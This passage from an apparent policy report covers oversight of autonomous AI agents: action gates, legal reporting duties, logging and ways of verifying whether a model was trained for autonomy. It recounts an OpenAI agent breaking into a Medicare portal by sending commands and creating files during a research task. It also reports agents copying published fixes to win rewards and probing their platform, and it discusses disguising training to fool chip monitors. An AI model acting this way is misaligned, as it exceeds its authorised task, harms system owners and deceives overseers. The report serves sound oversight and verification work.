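One way to do this is to put a gate between the agent and everything it can affect. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes such a system, with a trading agent as the example. Telling a model that it is a research analyst does not stop it from composing a valid order to a broker, so the gate checks the order whatever the model's instructions were. The process has six steps:

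1. The person or company behind the agent declares a ceiling: which actions it may take, with which resources, up to what value and with how much independence. Nothing later in the process can raise the ceiling.
2. Control software works out how much of that ceiling the current evidence supports.
3. The agent proposes an action, and the request goes to the gate, which Shajari calls a policy enforcement point.
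4. The gate consults a separate decision component, which answers permit, deny, hold or escalate. The last of these sends the request to someone with the authority to decide, such as a human approver.
5. A permitted request carries the version number of the authority under which the software approved it.
6. Just before the action takes effect, the gate compares that number with the current one. If they differ, it rejects the request, and the agent has to apply again from the start.

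Step 2 is the unusual part. The paper writes it as

A_eff = F(A, X, E, C, P), with A_eff never exceeding A

where A is the declared ceiling, X is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, E is the evidence that counts at the moment, C is the set of claims that the evidence supports, and P is the organisation's policy. A test result counts only if it is still valid and also applies to present conditions. Suppose the trading agent passed its tests in calm markets. In a crash, the results are still genuine but no longer apply, so the software might lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval for each trade or allow it only to make recommendations. The agent itself has not changed at all.

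The version number is needed because an agent's limit can change while an order waits. An order approved under version 41 may still be in the queue when new evidence reduces the limit and the version moves to 42. Without the final check, the queue would send an order that the software would no longer approve. The drug company has the same problem if the agent queues an order on Friday evening and the company freezes its spending on Saturday.

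Shajari also describes a safeguard against changing a request after it is approved. The software computes a digest, a short code derived from the details of an order, at approval and again at execution. If an agent got approval for one compound and then tried to buy another, the two codes would differ and the gate would block the order.

The gate's records may be as useful to a regulator as its refusals. They would show what the agent proposed, what the software decided and why, and the agent would not have written them. A legal duty to use a gate would also require little new technology. Shajari does not claim that checking each action is a new idea, and notes that Amazon's cloud business already offers rule-based control of agents' requests at a gateway.

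The evidence that the whole system works is limited, however. Shajari tested a prototype in prepared trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The prototype rejected outdated approvals before they reached the broker, reduced the agent's authority when evidence stopped applying and restored it when evidence returned. The tests show that the software worked as intended in one field. The prototype lacks the general version of the digest and cannot cancel one approved order without changing the agent's overall authority.

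The guarantee also depends on several things that the gate can't establish:

- Every route to the outside system must pass through a gate. An agent that finds another route leaves no record there.
- The software has to learn of changes promptly, and someone must have listed correctly which evidence depends on which conditions. Shajari treats the detection of unknown changes as an unsolved research problem.
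- The deployer sets the ceiling and usually much of the policy. A company can set both so generously that its agent never breaches them.

A rule that requires a gate would therefore also need a minimum standard for what the gate refuses.

### How the Medicare breach came to light

An incident in Australia shows how long a breach can go unnoticed even when records exist. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending for an internal evaluation broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was not a customer product, but the case is a favourable test of record-keeping because OpenAI had trained the model, set its task and kept the logs. With a rented model and a bought scaffold, the evidence would be spread over three companies.

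Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The dates are in Australian time, which is why many reports put the breach on 18 June.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
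| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of past agent runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. It attributed the further delay of about a month to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) records that both Houses of the Australian parliament set up a joint committee on AI during that month, on 20 August. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee on 6 October. He agreed that the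 breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The first public accounts were also too mild. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in September that the agent's contact with three other government sites looked "entirely normal". One was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and the November timeline describes an unsuccessful attempt to get non-public data from it shortly before the agent turned to the Medicare portal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites.

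Few of the candidate lines would have flagged the agent. It was doing web research, which belongs in the read-only tier, and looking up statistics has no effect that anyone needs to undo. A list of destinations would have shown an agent with a question about health spending visiting a health statistics site. The breach was in the content of its requests. According to OpenAI's email, the model sent commands through the portal's public interface, without an account or password, and the server ran them. It read parts of program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

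A gate like Shajari's would have needed a rule about what a web request may contain as well as where it may go. A rule requiring approval for each outside change might have covered the test file, but only if the scaffold classified a web request as a change.

OpenAI and Services Australia both had usable records, but OpenAI took almost two months to find the breach in its own. Services Australia's staff checked the portal's logs, to see whether the model had done only what OpenAI described, only after the agency received the email. A duty to keep logs would have changed little without a duty to review them. OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in real time during training and tests, and Kwon told the committee that this allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

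### What the law would require

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Several proposals would require notification or make agents easier to find.

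| Proposal | What it would require | Would it have covered the Medicare breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's planned law | Reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents | Probably, though the deadline is unsettled |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | National standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling agents | Not directly, since it sets standards for organisations with agents on their networks |
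| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (US) | Treats "unauthorized autonomous action" as an incident | Only for a model supplied to the Defense Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Reports within 15 days of learning of an incident | Probably not, because it excludes structured testing |

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and told journalists that reporting would be mandatory. But Recommendation 3 says only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets no reporting rule or start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, with a regulator that can impose penalties. It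 has not released the review's findings, so outsiders can't compare them with the tabled emails.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the US House of Representatives in September. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for discovering the agents on a network, verifying who built them, monitoring them and cutting off their access. The sponsors say employees or outside vendors may bring agents into a hospital or a utility without its knowledge, which would prevent it from checking them.

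The standards would help the drug company find a forgotten agent on its own computers. They would help the supplier less, unless agents also had to identify themselves to the systems they visit. Even then, an agent that breaks into a server might not identify itself truthfully. NIST is not a regulator, so its standards would bind only those whom a law or contract required to follow them.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, comes closest to making autonomy itself reportable. Its definition of a "covered incident" includes materially concerning model behaviour that the developer has not already disclosed to the Defense Department, and it lists "unauthorized autonomous action" as an example. The bill doesn't define that phrase. Applying it requires a record of what the agent was authorized to do, which a declared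 ceiling provides. Without one, a developer could say that its instruction to research medical spending covered whatever the model did to find the figures.

The Kill Switch Act's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a company discovers a breach, so it does not press companies to search for breaches, and a company that rarely reads its logs will rarely have anything to report. If the deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it did. But the deadline would not have covered the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach.

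The Australian review asked officials to consider making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. The threat of prosecution gives developers a reason not to look closely for such misconduct. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that notify the government promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which would weaken that incentive. A law could also require regular log searches and make failure to search a separate offence.

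Congress may go further in 2027, when Democrats control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking her FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting.

### Privacy and cost

A complete log of set-up D would contain the company's unpublished formula, the names of 40 researchers and the prices it pays. If a regulator collected such logs from every firm, thieves would have one place to attack. Customers would also have reason to object if model providers linked their requests to follow each job.

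A partial solution is for the deployer to keep the log and deposit only a digest of it with an outsider every hour, using the technique that Shajari applies to orders. Nobody can reconstruct the log from the digest, but changing a single entry afterwards would produce a different digest. An inspector with a reason to investigate could then ask for the full log and confirm against the digests that the deployer had not edited it. This check would not reveal entries that the scaffold never wrote, so the inspector would still need the supplier's records for comparison.

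The Medicare case shows why checks on agents can't be fully private. A log with only times and destinations would have looked innocent, so something has to examine the content of the requests. Software can do the first reading and show staff only the suspicious cases. Anthropic says it went through hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack, too many for any team of people to read, and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. Customers would still have to accept that software reads their work.

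The cost of checking depends heavily on scale. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search around 50 petabytes of past data for incidents. Few companies could afford that, but most have far fewer than the billions of runs OpenAI had to search. The drug company's agent sent 40 emails and placed one order, and a colleague could read that log in an hour. For larger fleets, checking actions as they happen avoids much of the later search, though OpenAI's continuous monitoring has also been expensive.

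A law could keep costs down by requiring full records only from systems with dangerous access. A text-only system like A would need little more than proof that it had no tools. The military bill similarly limits its requirements for logs and record retention to uses that the Defense Department classes as high-consequence. The law's cut-off would need care, because an exemption for agents that only look things up on the web would probably have covered the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

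## Whether anyone can verify that a model was not trained for autonomy

A developer that promises to build only reasoning models is making a claim about the tasks, data and rewards it chose in training. A deployed agent's logs don't cover that period, because they begin when someone switches the agent on. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI depends on such a claim, because its safety comes from what the developers leave out of training. The biotech company can't check the claim from the finished model, and a regulator can check it only with the developer's records or with evidence from outside the developer's control.

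### What the promise would have to cover

Agentic training teaches a model to complete tasks that take many steps with tools. Its forms vary. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters trained to work as an organisation, in which a lead agent hires up to eight specialists. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes an open-weight model built to control a computer through typed commands. Each practice in the table closely resembles one used in ordinary reasoning training.

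| Practice | Example | Close relative in reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Many-step environments with tools | Avalon-M1 practised in 147 of them | Software that runs the model's code once to mark it |
| Transcripts of agents in the data | IQuest ran an agent on over a million tasks and trained on the valid transcripts | Agent transcripts that turn up in text collected from the web |
| Rewards for finishing long tasks | Avalon-M1's tasks could last over five hours | A reward that arrives only at the end of a long proof |
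| Copying from another agent | IQuest-Q1 learned from several specialist models | Learning from another model's chains of thought |

IQuest put the transcripts into mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so a promise that covered only reinforcement learning would not cover them. IQuest also merged the weights of models that it had trained for different scaffolds. Merging combines existing weights arithmetically, so a developer could give a model some of an agent's skill without another training run.

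A rule could count training as agentic if the model, or a model it copies, gets a result back from a tool and then chooses another step. This would exempt training on mathematics problems that software marks once, and on writing a single well-formed tool call. It would cover the training of o3, which learned to search again when the first results were poor. It would also cover a model that practises chemistry by running simulations in a sealed sandbox, which many supporters of long reasoning would want to allow. Exempting sealed tools would fix that, but would require another list of tools. Cohen and colleagues' ban on long-term planning agents would instead depend on how far ahead the rewarded results lie.

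Even a precise promise can conflate the claim that the developer did no agentic training with the claim that the model can't work as an agent. A model could pick up some skill as an agent from the web without any agentic training, and a model given a small amount of agentic training could still be nearly useless as an agent. Company records and chip monitoring can help check the first claim, and behavioural tests can help check the second.

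### Company records

Agentic training leaves a lot of evidence. Developers need an environment for each family of tasks, with its tools and a program that scores the attempts, and they have to store, run and repair all of it. Zarov and colleagues break down 147 environments and their roughly 2.2 million tasks by sector. Software accounts for 48 of the environments, science and education for 22 and financial services for 21. During training, the company audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days and confirmed each finding in the raw event logs. It merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. An inspector with access to those repositories would know within minutes that the company had trained agents.

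Three records would be most useful to an inspector:

- The list of environments, with the tools in each and the dates on which the developer added or changed it.
- The reward specifications, meaning the programs that score attempts.
- The compute ledger, which gives the chip-hours that each run used.

The dates matter because the list changes during a run. Zarov and colleagues added some environments partway through, as they became available, so a list filed on the first day would have been incomplete by the end.

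A reward specification can also give a false picture of what the training taught. One family of Avalon's tasks asked agents to repair software, and the scoring program checked whether the repair worked. In 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit, agents instead fetched the original project or its published fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest, so in practice the environment rewarded agents for finding the answer online rather than for debugging. In 25 environments, agents also probed the platform they were running on. None of this appears in the list of environments, so an inspector needs a sample of the sessions as well as the specifications.

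Outsiders can do that kind of reading cheaply when developers publish the transcripts. The developers of SWE-agent-LM, a programming agent, released the 5,016 transcripts they trained it on, all of which had passed their tasks' tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 873 transcripts whose repairs differed from the reference repairs and ran both versions. In 19.4% of cases, the two gave different answers on an input mentioned in the task description. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 repairs to be wrong even though they had passed the tests. The probes cost $45.88 in model usage fees.

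Most developers publish much less. *IQuest-Q1* gives the total amount of text in its early training stages (29 trillion tokens) and describes the agent transcripts by category and by the number of tasks behind them. These details show that agentic training took place, but they aren't enough to examine what it rewarded. Reinforcement learning task sets are often commercially valuable secrets. A developer that claims to have done no agentic training would have no agentic records to publish, so an outsider would have to judge whether the records are missing because the training never happened.

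Signed training records could make a developer's claim that it did not train a model for autonomy more convincing. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs a developer's training job and signs a list of the data, settings and resulting model. Anyone can later check the list for tampering. The prototype handles small tasks on tables and images.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes much closer to commercially relevant language models. Each time training changes the weights, its software adds an entry to a chain of records, with fingerprints of the weights before and after the change and a digest of the data behind it. The software also reruns a random 1% or so of the changes to check that the declared method produces the recorded result. If these reruns were the only safeguard, a developer who falsified 100 changes would escape detection with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰,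 or about 37%, but one who falsified 500 would escape less than 1% of the time. The fingerprints are meant to catch changes that a developer makes between the recorded steps.

A verifier with access to the training data can use the finished certificate to check that the developer trained on the declared data and nothing else. The released weights must also match a fingerprint in the chain, so any training after the certified run would show up as a mismatch. If someone then reads the declared data and finds no agent transcripts, this comes closer than any other evidence in this section to proving that the model was not trained for autonomy.

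Liu and Sharma tested models of up to 2 billion parameters, using ordinary language-model training, not reinforcement learning. Training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The fast version of the system assumes that the developer can't forge or take apart a disguised program running on the developer's own machines. If a run starts from an existing model, that model needs a certificate too. When a developer publishes only the weights, a verifier can still check that a given text was not in the training data, but must have the text to do so.

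*OVIG* (2026) reviews the alternatives and finds that cryptographic proofs give strong guarantees but still require too much computation for routine training of large models. Secure areas inside chips require less computation, but known attacks make them an incomplete safeguard.

### Tests on the weights

If a developer won't open its records, an auditor could look for traces of its training in the model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a developer used a particular prompt in reinforcement learning. Older tests look for text that a model has partly memorised, and they work badly here because the model writes its own answers during reinforcement learning, so there is no fixed answer to memorise.

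The auditor needs a good deal of access:

- The weights of the finished model, or at least the probabilities it assigns to each token.
- The same model from before the reinforcement learning, or a near equivalent.
- A program that can mark the answers.
- For the best results, some similar prompts that the auditor knows were or were not in the training.

For each suspect prompt, the auditor collects eight answers from the finished model and eight from the earlier one, then measures how much more often the finished model succeeds and how far its wording has drifted from what the earlier model would have written. A simple classifier combines these measurements into a score.

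The researchers ran the test on Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that they had trained on competition mathematics. The test's AUC, the chance that it scores a prompt from the training set higher than one from outside it, was between 0.71 and 0.84, depending on the model and the training method. Random guessing would give 0.5. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only one outside prompt in 1,000, the test identified between 7% and 15% of the training prompts. For a model trained to call tools correctly, the AUC was about 0.70, and the test identified about 23% of the training prompts at the same false-positive rate.

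A test with those rates is weak evidence about one prompt but could be strong evidence across many. Suppose the owner of a private set of 1,000 agent tasks suspects that a developer trained on it. The strict test should flag about one task if the developer did not, and between 70 and 150 if it did and the rates for mathematics apply. These estimates assume the classifier suits the model, which it may not. Accuracy dropped sharply when Liu and colleagues built the classifier for one reinforcement learning method and used it on a model trained with another.

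The test can't support a general claim that a model had no agentic training. The auditor has to supply the prompts, so a developer with 2.2 million tasks could pass a check against any 1,000 that it never used. The traces also depend on how much the model learned from each prompt. On problems that both versions of the model always solved, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55, about the same as guessing. The researchers' full run went through its prompts 60 times, and early in training their test did little better than chance. A developer with millions of tasks may show its model each one only a few times, which would probably leave a much fainter trace.

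It also does not help a customer such as the biotech company, which sees only the text of the answers. Without the token probabilities, results were mixed, and the strict test caught under 1% of the prompts for one of the two training methods.

A cruder test might answer the general question better. During training, IQuest's engineers measured how well their model predicted unseen agent transcripts. An auditor with a model's weights could do the same and compare the result with how well the model predicts ordinary text and code. If it predicted an agent's next command unusually well, that would suggest it was trained on many transcripts. The model would have less opportunity to hold back because the auditor would not have to ask it to perform a task. But the test could not distinguish deliberate agentic training from transcripts that were included in web text, and IQuest used it to steer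 training, so its value to an auditor is untested.

### Monitoring the chips

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which are harder to hide than transcripts. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out an early plan for using these chips as evidence. Each chip would occasionally log a snapshot of the weights it was working on. If an inspector later examined the chip, the developer would have to produce a record of a training run that led to that snapshot. The inspector would check that the record was authentic and that the run complied with the rules.

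Proposals in 2025 filled in other parts of the scheme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which chips issue certificates for the computation used in each piece of work. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has can add up the certificates and see how many chip-hours are unaccounted for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, and housing chips in small groups with connections too slow to share the results of a large training run in time to be useful. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) would have chips certify which stage of development they were working on, such as initial training, later improvement or deployment.

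Most of these schemes rely on equipment inside the operator's building. In 2026 several researchers tried to detect training from signals an inspector could collect independently, using the fact that a chip's electricity use changes with the work it is doing.

| Work | What it measures | Result without disguise | Result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Current flowing into one chip | Classifies 97% of samples correctly | Weak against some disguises, until a second test |
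| October | Simulated power use of a whole data centre | Detects at least 96% of runs in five minutes | Catches at least 87% of the best-hidden runs within a day |
| November | Current into one chip, compared with a recording of permitted work | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | Flags at least 99.9% of five-second samples |

In their September paper, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work on one Nvidia chip and found that training is easiest to recognise when the chip updates the weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead used measurements from the chips' own sensors on 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson reviews both kinds of work and reports that detection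 fell as low as 43% for sensor data and 48% for electrical current when the operator used a disguise that the classifier had not seen. Gargiulo and Kulp's additional check for each weight update brought their figure back to at least 98%.

Kimpson's own method, in the November row, avoids having to anticipate disguises. An inspector first records the chip doing the work that the operator has declared, such as answering users' requests, and then treats anything that looks different as suspicious. The method caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds. It fails if the operator can slip some training into the recording, because the detector then treats training as normal. Kimpson tested the method on one chip with a small model, and did not test it against an operator who adjusted the disguise in response to the detector.

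An inspector may find it easier to meter the building's power supply. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for the rhythm of large training runs, in which thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results. They tried eight ways to hide the rhythm, and only the most extreme version of one defeated their detector. In small tests, that version needed 93% to 267% more computing to train a model equally well. All their power data was simulated, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would set off the detector.

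These methods are good at separating training from use, but enforcing a rule against agentic training requires distinguishing one kind of training from another. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, and the same kind of calculation updates the weights whether the transcript contains algebra or emails to suppliers. The agents' own work may look like ordinary use. Avalon's chips alternated between running the agents and updating the model, while the tools kept working in the background.

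Verification could also miss small training runs. Kimpson and colleagues count a data centre as compliant if it mainly answers requests, even if it also carries out four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs that together use about a tenth of the chips' power. This is reasonable for a treaty about giant models, but a developer could fit a lot of agentic fine-tuning into that tenth.

Network traffic may reveal more than electricity use about the work being done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that stores a timestamped digest of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for all the traffic. Agent tasks that use the live web would then leave evidence, but tasks run in a sandbox inside the data centre might not. *Verifying International Agreements on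 AI* cautions that an operator could disguise models or data as harmless traffic.

Chip monitoring is therefore most useful for checking the developer's record of its training runs, because it can reveal a large run that the developer left out. Someone still has to inspect the tasks in the declared runs.

### Behavioural tests and the cost of restoring a skill

A regulator could ignore how a model was trained and test whether it can work as an agent. If skilled evaluators can't get it to finish long tasks, the promise has held for practical purposes. But the result depends on how well the evaluators draw out the model's abilities. The model or its developer may deliberately hold back, and even an honest test can mislead. With a scaffold and prompting alone, Zhang and colleagues' small reasoning model scored less than half of what it reached after they trained it to act, so an evaluator who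 stopped at prompting would have underestimated it.

Strong elicitation therefore has to include some training, though the amount can be small. Most of the gain in that case came from a few thousand worked examples. The 32-billion-parameter SWE-agent-LM solves 40.2% of a well-known set of real programming problems after training on 5,016 transcripts. Rajan also examined a similar model trained on 3,231.

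A rough calculation shows how little computing this takes. Training uses about six operations per parameter for each token. If each of the 5,016 transcripts has 20,000 tokens (an assumption) and the model reads them three times, the total is

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

That is about 1/170,000 of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier for the Kill Switch Act, the training would take 39 chip-hours and cost about $100. Real projects are less efficient. Producing good transcripts also costs much more than training on them, but SWE-agent-LM's transcripts are already public.

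These cases are limited evidence about a withheld skill. Neither model came from a developer that had deliberately avoided agentic training. The tasks were also far shorter than a weekend on the drug project, and a few thousand transcripts may teach a model to use tools without teaching it to persist for days. Avalon's results partly show what longer training adds. Its average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so the model already had most of the measured ability before this expensive stage began.

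Evaluators could train a copy of the model on 100 transcripts, then 1,000, then 5,000, and record its score each time, which would be more informative than a pass or fail. A model that becomes a competent agent after 100 transcripts is effectively an agent already, even if its records show no training for autonomy. The appeals court's test for autodiallers, applied to models, would require the same measurement. For an open-weight model, the result would show how much protection the promise gives, because anyone can do the extra training. If customers can reach a model only through the provider's servers, the provider can refuse to retrain it or can inspect the training data they send.

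### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Proving that a developer did no agentic training requires accounting for every training run, every dataset, every model that the new one copied or absorbed, and every change made after training ended, whereas one environment or one batch of transcripts is enough to prove that it did some.

Checking a random sample of training runs is useful only if violations are frequent. Suppose a developer does 1,000 training runs in a year and an inspector examines 50 at random. If 100 of the runs were agentic, the inspector has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. If only one was agentic, the chance of finding it is 5%.

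Compute accounting has the same limit. A company with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. Even if its ledger matches the chips' certificates for 99% of them, the remaining 1% would be enough for more than 20,000 runs the size of the 39-hour example. The accounts could therefore rule out a secret project on the scale of Avalon's much more convincingly than a small secret fine-tuning run.

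A model's ancestry is even harder to verify. A model that learned from another company's agent may have had no training environments of its own, and the proof would be in that company's files. IQuest says its model helped develop its successors under human supervision, which is another way an agent's behavior could pass into a model whose own records show no training for autonomy.

A developer could more easily support a narrower promise that it used no more than a stated number of chip-hours for training in many-step environments, and that the released weights are the ones the certified run produced. Inspectors could test both parts, and the promise would cover the large, deliberate training that makes models good at long tasks. It would not cover small amounts of fine-tuning, which nobody can yet rule out.

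### Who could look

A developer's employees know whether it trained a model for autonomy. Somebody wrote and repaired the code in Avalon's 114 environment repositories, and a company could hardly build a comparable collection without many of its engineers noticing. Kimpson and colleagues mention interviews and whistleblower programmes among the possible sources for a verifier, but the verifier has to trust the staff. A law could strengthen this channel by protecting employees who report undeclared agentic training and requiring a named executive to sign the list of environments.

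Outside evaluators could also do the checking. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company can watch runs begin, compare the ledger with the running jobs and ask an engineer what an environment is for. They could also pick and open the 50 sampled runs without the developer knowing the selection in advance. Their independence depends on the terms they work under. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, and a pledge gives the public no right to see what an evaluator saw. Evaluators who could publish one sentence without the company's approval, such as "we found agentic training in runs declared as text-only", would be much more useful than evaluators who needed its permission to publish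 a long report.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so they won't depend on a company's goodwill. But a year is a long time in this industry, and by the time the auditors arrive, the developer may have replaced the model and discarded the session logs. The law would therefore also need to require developers to keep environment lists, reward programs and a random sample of sessions.

OpenAI has proposed safety cases for training runs. A safety case resembles Feng and colleagues' autonomy case, but argues that an activity is acceptably safe. The developer, who has the information, must make the argument. If written before a run starts, a safety case could list the environments and planned tools, which would give embedded evaluators something specific to check. But it need not show that the run avoids training the model for autonomy. A developer could write a good safety case for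 a run made up entirely of agentic training by pointing to offline web pages, monitoring and a tested sandbox, as OpenAI did when it resumed training in October. A regulator who wanted to limit autonomy would have to ask for a separate statement of what the run will teach the model to do, and then send someone to read the transcripts.
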